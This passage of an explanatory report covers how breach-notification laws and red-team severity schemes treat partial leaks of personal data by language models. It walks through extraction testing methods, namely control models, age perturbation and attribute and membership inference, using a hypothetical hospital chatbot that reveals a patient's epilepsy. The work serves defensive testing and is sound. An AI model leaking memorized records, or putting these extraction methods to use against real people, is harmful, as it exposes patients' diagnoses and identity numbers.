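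### How many digits can remain visible?

Several statutes define redaction by how many digits remain visible. Unusually for privacy law, they therefore set an exact limit on how much of a number can leak before it counts as exposed.

| State | Words of the statute | Digits of a Social Security number still hidden | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | "no more than the last four digits" | 5 | 100,000 |
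| Arizona | "not more than the last four digits are accessible" | 5 | 100,000 |
| Indiana | "not more than five (5) digits" | 4 | 10,000 |

Arizona adds that "at least two digits have been removed", which matters for short numbers. If an account number has five digits, Pennsylvania's wording would let the last four remain visible, leaving ten possibilities, while Arizona's would leave at least 100.

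The effect of Indiana's limit, which looks the most lenient, depends on which five digits of a Social Security number are visible, and the statute does not specify them. Revealing the last four digits, as all three states allow, can make the full number easier to guess than revealing the first five. For people born between 1989 and 2003, an attacker who saw the last four digits and used Acquisti and Gross's method would have had a 44% chance of completing the number with one guess. An attacker who saw the first five would still have faced up to 10,000 possible endings.

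HIPAA's safe harbor, by contrast, treats the last four digits as identifying. Breach laws mainly aim to prevent fraud with a whole number, while the safe harbor aims to stop anyone from recognising a patient. But the last four digits are also useful for fraud when a call centre accepts them as proof of identity.

Legislators wrote these definitions with companies that black out digits in mind, and the definitions fit a model's mistakes less well. Suppose a model prints a name and a Social Security number with one wrong digit. The output shows eight correct digits, which is above every limit in the table, but the company could reply that it does not contain the person's Social Security number. None of the three definitions addresses that argument. Still, it would be a poor reason not to report the leak, because only 81 candidates remain for the real number.

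### HIPAA presumes a breach

HIPAA avoids much of the European uncertainty because its definition of a breach does not require a failure of security. If a hospital discloses patient information in a way HIPAA's privacy rules do not permit, the law presumes a breach. The hospital can rebut this presumption by assessing at least four factors and showing "a low probability that the protected health information has been compromised". The table applies the four factors to two answers that a hospital's chatbot might give to a member of the public.

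| Factor | "Ruth Calder has epilepsy" | "Patient KD-5520-7314 has epilepsy" |
|---|---|---|
| The type of information, and how easily someone could identify the patient | A diagnosis with a name | A diagnosis with a number that few outsiders can link to a name |
| Who received it | A stranger with no duty of confidence | The same |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | Yes, if the logs show that the chatbot delivered the answer | The same |
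| How far the hospital has reduced the risk | Blocking the answer does not remove copies | The hospital can also stop confirming patient numbers by telephone |

The hospital could not plausibly claim a low probability for the first answer. It has a reasonable case for the second, unless the recipient was an insurer with patient numbers in its files. The third factor usually helps a hospital that recovers a lost laptop and finds nobody opened the files, but it rarely helps with a chatbot because the person who asked normally receives the leaked data.

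Until 2013, a disclosure counted as a breach only if it posed a significant risk of harm to the patient. The hospital now bears the burden of proof, and the test concerns the information rather than the harm, so Calder would not have to show that her employer had found out. The hospital must tell affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. It must also tell the federal health department, within the same period if 500 or more people are affected and otherwise in an annual report.

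Health apps not covered by HIPAA come under a separate rule from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency amended the rule in 2024 to make clear that a "breach of security" includes a company's own unauthorised disclosures as well as break-ins. The EU has no equivalent clarification.

### Three findings under the rules

Suppose users of the hospital's chatbot have received each of the following. The identity number is a national one, such as a Social Security number. The European column assumes that a regulator would accept the leak as a breach of security.

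| Finding | GDPR now | Typical state law | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name with the last four digits of an identity number | Probably notify the regulator | No notice, because the number counts as redacted | Presumed breach |
| A full identity number without a name | Probably notify the regulator | Usually no notice | Presumed breach |
| A named person's diagnosis | Notify the regulator and tell the person | Depends on whether the state lists medical information | Breach |

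Under the GDPR, the first finding is serious enough to report if banks or call centres use those four digits to check who someone is. If they don't, the hospital could argue that a risk is unlikely. Under the Council's position, the hospital would probably only have to keep its own record of this finding, not report it. Under HIPAA, the digits matter less than the name, because a name in a hospital's letters can show that the person was a patient there.

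A leaked identification number is harder to misuse without a name, but lenders, public offices and criminals with a stolen database can still connect it to its owner. In Europe, this makes it difficult to argue that the leak is unlikely to put that person at risk. Most US state laws cover a number only when it leaks with a name, although Indiana's covers an unredacted Social Security number on its own.

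A leaked diagnosis is the clearest case for reporting in Europe and under HIPAA, but the least consistent under state law. California and Arizona list diagnoses among the data their breach laws cover, but Indiana's general breach law does not. A company covered by neither HIPAA nor the Federal Trade Commission's rule might have to tell a Californian that its chatbot had revealed her epilepsy, while a patient in Indiana whose epilepsy was also revealed might never find out.

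## How should a red team grade a partial disclosure?

A company often first hears about a leak from its red team, the people it has asked to attack its model. They usually grade each finding, which affects how quickly the company fixes the problem and whether it considers telling anyone else. Most website flaws are easier to grade than a model's leaks, because a site either shows one customer another's file or it doesn't. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws are harder to classify, report and fix because they often involve systems that behave probabilistically. For example, a model might name a patient's diagnosis in one answer out of 300, and that answer might be a guess.

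### What the published schemes leave open

Microsoft publishes severity grades for several kinds of inference about a model's training data. The grades are Low, Moderate and Important, and they depend mainly on the type of attack and how confidential the data are.

| What the attacker can do | Confidential or highly confidential data | General business data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
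| Infer a sensitive attribute of a record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Tell whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Infer a sensitive property of the whole dataset | Moderate | Low | Low |

Leaking a single attribute gets the same grade as leaking a whole record. This seems right, since Ruth Calder could lose a job over her diagnosis whether or not the rest of the letter leaks. Revealing that someone is in the training data gets a lower grade, even if the data came from an epilepsy clinic and membership reveals the same diagnosis. A tester can avoid the lower grade in that case by reporting the finding as attribute inference.

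These grades apply only if an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", but Microsoft gives no figure for this. Its example for reconstruction is a "sufficiently accurate copy" that the attacker could not have made without the model. This example includes a no-model baseline but leaves open whether an identity number with one wrong digit is accurate enough.

The data classes come from Microsoft's severity classification for online services, which defines the two confidential classes by harm to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers. Someone who merely appears in the training data may not belong to any of these groups. Real-time location data counts as "General", although a few location points can single out most people. The classification rates a missing access control that exposes another customer's sensitive data as Critical, the grade above Important,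 but rates reconstructing that data through a model as Important at most. The lower rating may be justified because a model's output is usually less certain than a stolen file, but a correct output exposes the customer just as much.

Google (2023) used a simpler test in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Extracting training data qualified only if it leaked "sensitive, non-public information". This is a useful first filter, and it would exclude the hospital's standard closing paragraph. But Google described the attack as reconstructing "verbatim" examples, so it was unclear whether a near copy qualified. Google also gave "membership inference" as another name for the attack, although membership inference need not reconstruct anything. It was also unclear from the criteria whether a phone number is still public after its owner has deleted the page.

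Google has since changed the programme, announcing a separate one for AI in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). The new programme covers attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and pays up to $15,000 for taking sensitive data from Google's main AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo describe its focus as security flaws and specific kinds of abuse. Their examples involve indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. None of these accounts mentions memorized training data, so the 2023 criteria may not reflect what Google pays for now.

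OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance for developers, includes *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* in a list of security risks. The entry names the kinds of information to look for, such as health records and passwords, and suggests ways to protect them, but has no severity scale. One suggestion is to use pattern matching to find and remove confidential content. Pattern matching would catch a complete patient number, but probably not a sentence about a woman born in 1968 who lives in a certain village and drives for work.

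NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal without rating their harm, so testers can use it to name an attack but need another way to decide how serious the result is. It places attribute inference under data reconstruction and treats membership inference separately, though it notes that membership alone can expose someone in a study of a rare disease. NIST also warns that a model may reveal an e-mail address but attach it to the wrong person.

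Developers' own reports on their models tend to measure memorized text by its length and its similarity to the training data. Google's VaultGemma test, for example, looked for 50-token passages that differed from the original in no more than 10% of their tokens. A model that printed an eight-token patient number correctly but got the rest of the passage wrong would pass this test, while a model could fail by reproducing 50 tokens of boilerplate that contained no personal information.

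### ENISA's severity formula

Data protection offers a scheme that starts from the person instead of the attack. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, developed it with experts from the Greek and German privacy regulators. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013) is a working document that predates both the GDPR and chatbots built on large language models. Its formula is

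severity = data processing context × ease of identification + circumstances of the breach

The assessor scores the data processing context from 1 to 4. Simple data such as names and contact details start at 1, behavioural data at 2, financial data at 3 and sensitive data at 4. The assessor then adjusts the score for what the data reveal in context. A list of names and phone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a supermarket, 2 if it comes from a seller of luxury cars, 3 if it comes from a pharmacy for people with diabetes and 4 if it names undercover police.

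The same adjustment works well for partial leaks. In ENISA's examples about blood tests, the score depends on what a reader could conclude:

| What the data reveal | Score |
|---|---|
| The person had general blood tests | 1 |
| The person had blood tests in a hospital emergency room | 2 |
| The person had a test for a certain disease, without the result | 3 |
| The test results | 4 |

Ease of identification is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A full name scores 0.25 if many people in the country share it, 0.5 if only a few do, 0.75 if few or no others in a small city have it, and 1 if it comes with a birth date and an e-mail address. A code such as a patient number scores 0.25 if linking it to a person requires the hospital's register.

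The circumstances add to the result. Disclosure to a number of known recipients adds 0.25, disclosure to an unknown number adds 0.5, and malicious intent adds another 0.5. Altered or unavailable data can add up to 0.5 each. ENISA then divides the totals into four levels:

| Total | Severity | Typical consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Low | Irritation or lost time |
| 2 to below 3 | Medium | Extra costs, stress or fear |
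| 3 to below 4 | High | Loss of a job, money or property |
| 4 or more | Very high | Lasting illness, inability to work or death |

Suppose a public chatbot's answers have been revealing Calder's epilepsy to users, and nobody was trying to harm her. Her diagnosis scores 4 for context, and the unknown number of recipients adds 0.5. The rest of the score depends on how the answers identify her.

| What users can see | Calculation | Severity |
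|---|---|---|
| Only her patient number | 4 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Low |
| Her name, which few people in the country share | 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 | Medium |
| Her name, to readers in her own area | 4 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 3.5 | High |
| Her name, birth date and e-mail address | 4 × 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 | Very high |

If the chatbot gives only her name, 3.5 is the best score. The people most likely to act on the information are her employer and neighbours, who would easily recognise her.

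The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, uses a simplified version for breaches of its own data. Its *PDB Assessment Methodology* (2023) scores each factor from 0 to 2 and adds all three. Totals of 0 to 2 are low, 3 to 4 medium, and 5 to 6 high. Calder's name and diagnosis would score 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which is high. Her patient number and diagnosis would score 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is medium, whereas ENISA's method rates them low. Multiplying makes more sense in principle, because a diagnosis that nobody can connect to a person does little harm, but adding is more cautious when a tester can't be sure who holds a list of patient numbers.

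Neither version was designed for model outputs that might be guesses. A diagnosis that appears once in 230,000 attempts scores the same as one that appears every time. ENISA also lets an assessor lower the score when the data are known to be inaccurate. That makes sense for an out-of-date address, but not when a chatbot falsely states that a real man was convicted of murder.

### A grading procedure

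The following procedure combines these schemes with the research on memorization and is not an established standard. It has four grades: none, low, medium and high. A tester answers eight questions in order.

| Question | Answers that lower the grade | Answers that raise it on their own |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the detail true? | It matches no real person | It is nearly correct, and an attacker could cheaply find the correct version |
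| 2. Did it come from training? | It was a guess, or came from a web search or the user's own text | None |
| 3. Whom does it identify, alone or combined? | It fits thousands of people | It identifies the person in another finding |
| 4. How sensitive is it? | It is routine contact or business information | It could put someone in physical danger |
| 5. How much does it add to the baseline? | Models trained without the person's records do as well | None |
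| 6. How much prior knowledge and how many queries does it take? | The attacker needs most of the record or thousands of queries | Ordinary users see it without trying |
| 7. Can the tester repeat it? | It is rare, and an attacker could not recognise the right answer | None |
| 8. Was it already public? | Anyone can easily find it today in a similar context | None |

The answers to the third and fourth questions set a provisional grade, because they show what could happen to whom. A tester can use ENISA's formula for this and count "very high" as high. The other answers then adjust the grade. An answer in the last column raises it by one level. The exception is a risk of physical danger, which makes the grade high regardless of the other answers if the detail could help someone find or recognise the person. For example, the home address of someone hiding from a violent partner should never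 get a low grade, even though it is only contact information.

The grade can fall to none if no real person is involved, or if the person's record contributed nothing. Difficulty of extraction, poor repeatability and public availability should together lower the grade by no more than one level, because attacks become more efficient and public information can do new harm in a new context. A detail that took 5,000 queries to extract this year may take 50 next year.

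The second and fifth questions overlap but can have different answers. Suppose control models trained without Calder's letters predict epilepsy in 50% of answers, and the model under test predicts it in 95%. Some of the output came from training on her letters, and the increase over the baseline is 45 percentage points. If the control models predicted it in 94% of answers, the tester would have little evidence of memorization and almost no additional exposure to report.

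A grade of none means only that the tester found no leak of training data. The output may still harm someone, as when a chatbot makes up a phone number that belongs to a real person and gives it to strangers. The tester should then report the problem separately, with its own severity, so that the company doesn't ignore it just because it didn't come from memorized data.

### Five findings

The table applies the procedure to five findings. The last two both assume that the output names the patient.

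| Finding | Grade as a training-data leak | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice layout with invented values | None | One of the values belongs to a real customer |
| A guessed work e-mail address | None | The address reveals an employer that the tester did not supply |
| A name and an identity number with one wrong digit | High | Nobody outside can check the possible corrections |
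| A diagnosis that control models also predict | None | The control models had also trained on facts about the patient |
| A diagnosis that disappears when the patient's age is changed | High, with moderate confidence | Control models behave in the same way |

The invoice's layout relates to no customer, but the tester has to check every value before calling them all invented, because a model can fill in a false name and total while keeping a real customer's address. The company's own bank details usually don't matter for privacy, since it prints them on every invoice. The tester can report a realistic layout as a business risk because it could help a criminal forge invoices, though anyone who has received one of the company's invoices could do the same.

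Suppose the tester gives the model Calder's name and employer, and it correctly gives her work e-mail address, which is her first name, a dot and her surname at the company's domain. It does equally well for employees who joined after its training data was collected, so its correct answer isn't evidence that it memorized hers. Microsoft grades an online service that leaks e-mail addresses through an external interface as Moderate, but that example concerns services that can confirm who has an account, and a model's guess doesn't confirm anything. The result would be more serious if the tester had supplied only Calder's name, because the model would then have revealed where she works.

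Suppose a model outputs a nine-digit identity number with one wrong digit. If all nine digits were random, a single guess would have about an 82 in a billion chance of getting at least eight right, so memorization is the likely explanation unless someone could predict the number's pattern from a birth date. An attacker who knows that one digit is wrong has only 81 candidates to check. The finding deserves a high grade if a bank or public office will confirm the correct number, and a medium grade otherwise.

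ENISA's formula is less helpful here because its data categories don't explicitly cover identity numbers. If the tester treats the number as simple data, the score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is low. Treating it like card details that could enable fraud gives 4 × 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, which is very high. The second score is closer to the real risk wherever lenders accept the number as proof of identity.

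Suppose the prompt gives Calder's name and the drug she takes. The model names epilepsy in 60 of 100 answers, and control models trained without her letters do so in 57. The difference could easily be chance, and the drug explains most of the result. The finding is not a training-data leak, but the company's product will still tell anyone who asks that a named woman probably has epilepsy. It seems reasonable to give that a medium grade as a separate finding, since the user already knew about the drug and could have looked up what it treats.

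The control comparison can also hide a leak. Suppose the hospital fine-tuned both the model and its controls from the same original model, which had memorized a web page about Calder's epilepsy. All of them would name her diagnosis. The comparison would correctly rule out the hospital's letters as the source, but it would not detect the leak from the web page. If the control models predict epilepsy from her name alone, that is a warning sign, and the tester should try other patients' names. If the models answer "epilepsy" for everybody, it is just their default answer, but if they do so only for Calder, they have probably learned about her from another source.

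Suppose the model names epilepsy in 18 of 20 answers when the prompt gives Calder's correct age, 58, but in only 2 of 20 when it gives 57 or 59. A year makes almost no medical difference at that age, so this suggests the model is recalling her record. A drop when the age changes from 8 to 58 would be much weaker evidence, because some kinds of epilepsy mainly affect children.

The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the order of two sentences. If that makes the diagnosis disappear too, the model may just be sensitive to wording. Until the tester has run control models, they should grade the finding high, with moderate confidence. The grade would fall to medium if an attacker needed most of Calder's letter to write the prompt.

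### Reporting rates and uncertainty

"The model leaked 60 times" is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the testers made and how many people the leaks concerned. Suppose they chose 50 patients at random, made 100 attempts to extract each one's diagnosis, and succeeded 20 times for each of three patients and never for the others.

| Rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 60 of 5,000 (1.2%) |
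| Patients exposed at least once | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Successful attempts for each exposed patient | 20 of 100 (20%) |

All of these figures are correct, but a report that gave only the first would make the leak look much less serious than it is for those three patients. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of patients exposed runs from about 2% to 16%. Treating all 5,000 attempts as independent would give an interval of about 0.9% to 1.5%, which is far too narrow because repeated attempts on one patient reveal little about the others.

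The report should also describe the prompts, the model's version and settings, and what the testers knew in advance, and give the same rates for control records. Without the control rates, a reader can't tell whether three exposed patients are more than the model would have guessed by chance.

Testers should record their uncertainty separately from the severity. If they gave a medium grade to a serious leak that may not be real, a company would treat it like a confirmed leak of something less harmful. But a possible leak of a patient's diagnosis needs another test today, while a confirmed leak of office phone numbers may only need a routine fix. Microsoft's rule combines uncertainty and severity by excluding any finding in which the attacker's confidence is too low. That helps a company sort through thousands of outside reports, but it is risky for a red team, which can still run the test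 that would show whether the leak is real.

A useful entry might read: "Severity is high. Confidence that the detail came from training is moderate. The model gave the true age in 18 of 20 answers and was one year off in the other 2. Control models have not been tested yet." If the control models later predict the same diagnosis, the testers can revise their confidence that it came from training, but the diagnosis is still just as sensitive. They shouldn't wait for perfect evidence before telling the company about a serious finding, because legal deadlines for reporting may depend on when the company learned of the leak.

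### When finding nothing proves little

A test that finds no leaks still leaves room for a leak rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials with no leaks | 95% upper limit | Leaks still possible per million similar queries |
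|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If a red team finds no leaks in 300 trials, a hospital chatbot that answers 10,000 similar questions a day could still leak up to about 100 times a day.

The trials must also be independent. With greedy decoding, 300 runs of the same prompt amount to one trial. Even with random sampling, 300 attempts on Calder's letter measure only how often that prompt exposes her. To estimate what share of patients are at risk, the testers need a random sample of patients. If one in 10,000 is exposed, they would have to test about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one exposed patient.

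The formula also holds only if testers recognise every leak. If their scoring method catches only a quarter of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 12/n. This is a realistic concern because in Cooper and colleagues' experiment, the standard exact-match test found about a quarter as many passages as the most permissive one. Testers can check their method by planting invented records in a copy of the model's training data and seeing how many they recover. If they can't recover records that the model has certainly memorised, their failure to find real ones is very weak evidence that the model doesn't leak.

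A zero result also applies only to the attack that produced it. VaultGemma reproduced none of about a million training samples, which limits the rate to roughly three in a million for similar samples and prompts. A better attack could still extract some training data, and NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

### Checking a finding without exposing anyone

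Testers shouldn't call an extracted phone number to find out whether it is real, as an attacker could, because the call could frighten the person or reveal the leak to whoever answers. For the same reason, they shouldn't e-mail a leaked address or try a leaked password or API key on a live service.

The owner of the training data can usually check the detail instead. At the hospital, someone who already has access to patient records could search for the number and tell the testers whether it matches, or how many digits are wrong, without showing them the rest of the file. If the number isn't in the hospital's data, the testers may have to leave open whether it belongs to anyone.

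Hashing, which turns a value into a scrambled code, is not enough to protect a short number during this check, because a computer can quickly hash all one billion nine-digit numbers and look for the matching code. The hospital could add a secret key to the hash, but comparing the numbers inside its own system is simpler.

Searching for a leaked detail online can spread it further, because the search company receives the query. Giving a patient's details to an AI agent creates the same problem, and the agent might succeed in identifying her. To find out whether a birth year, village and job identify someone, testers can ask the hospital to count the patients who match, without giving their names. They can separately test an agent's ability to identify people by using invented people or volunteers.

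Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google requires people to verify their findings before submitting them. An outside tester can check a memorized detail the same way that would help trace Fernando's phone number, by turning web search off and using invented names as controls. The company can then check its own training data.

Testers should also stop once they have enough evidence. If ten patients' diagnoses are enough to show that a prompt works, extracting another thousand makes the report slightly more precise but exposes a thousand more people. The report can mask names and numbers, and the company can keep the full outputs in a restricted file and delete them when it no longer needs them. Testers should mask a nearly correct number as carefully as a correct one, since a reader who knows that one digit is wrong would have few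 corrections to try.
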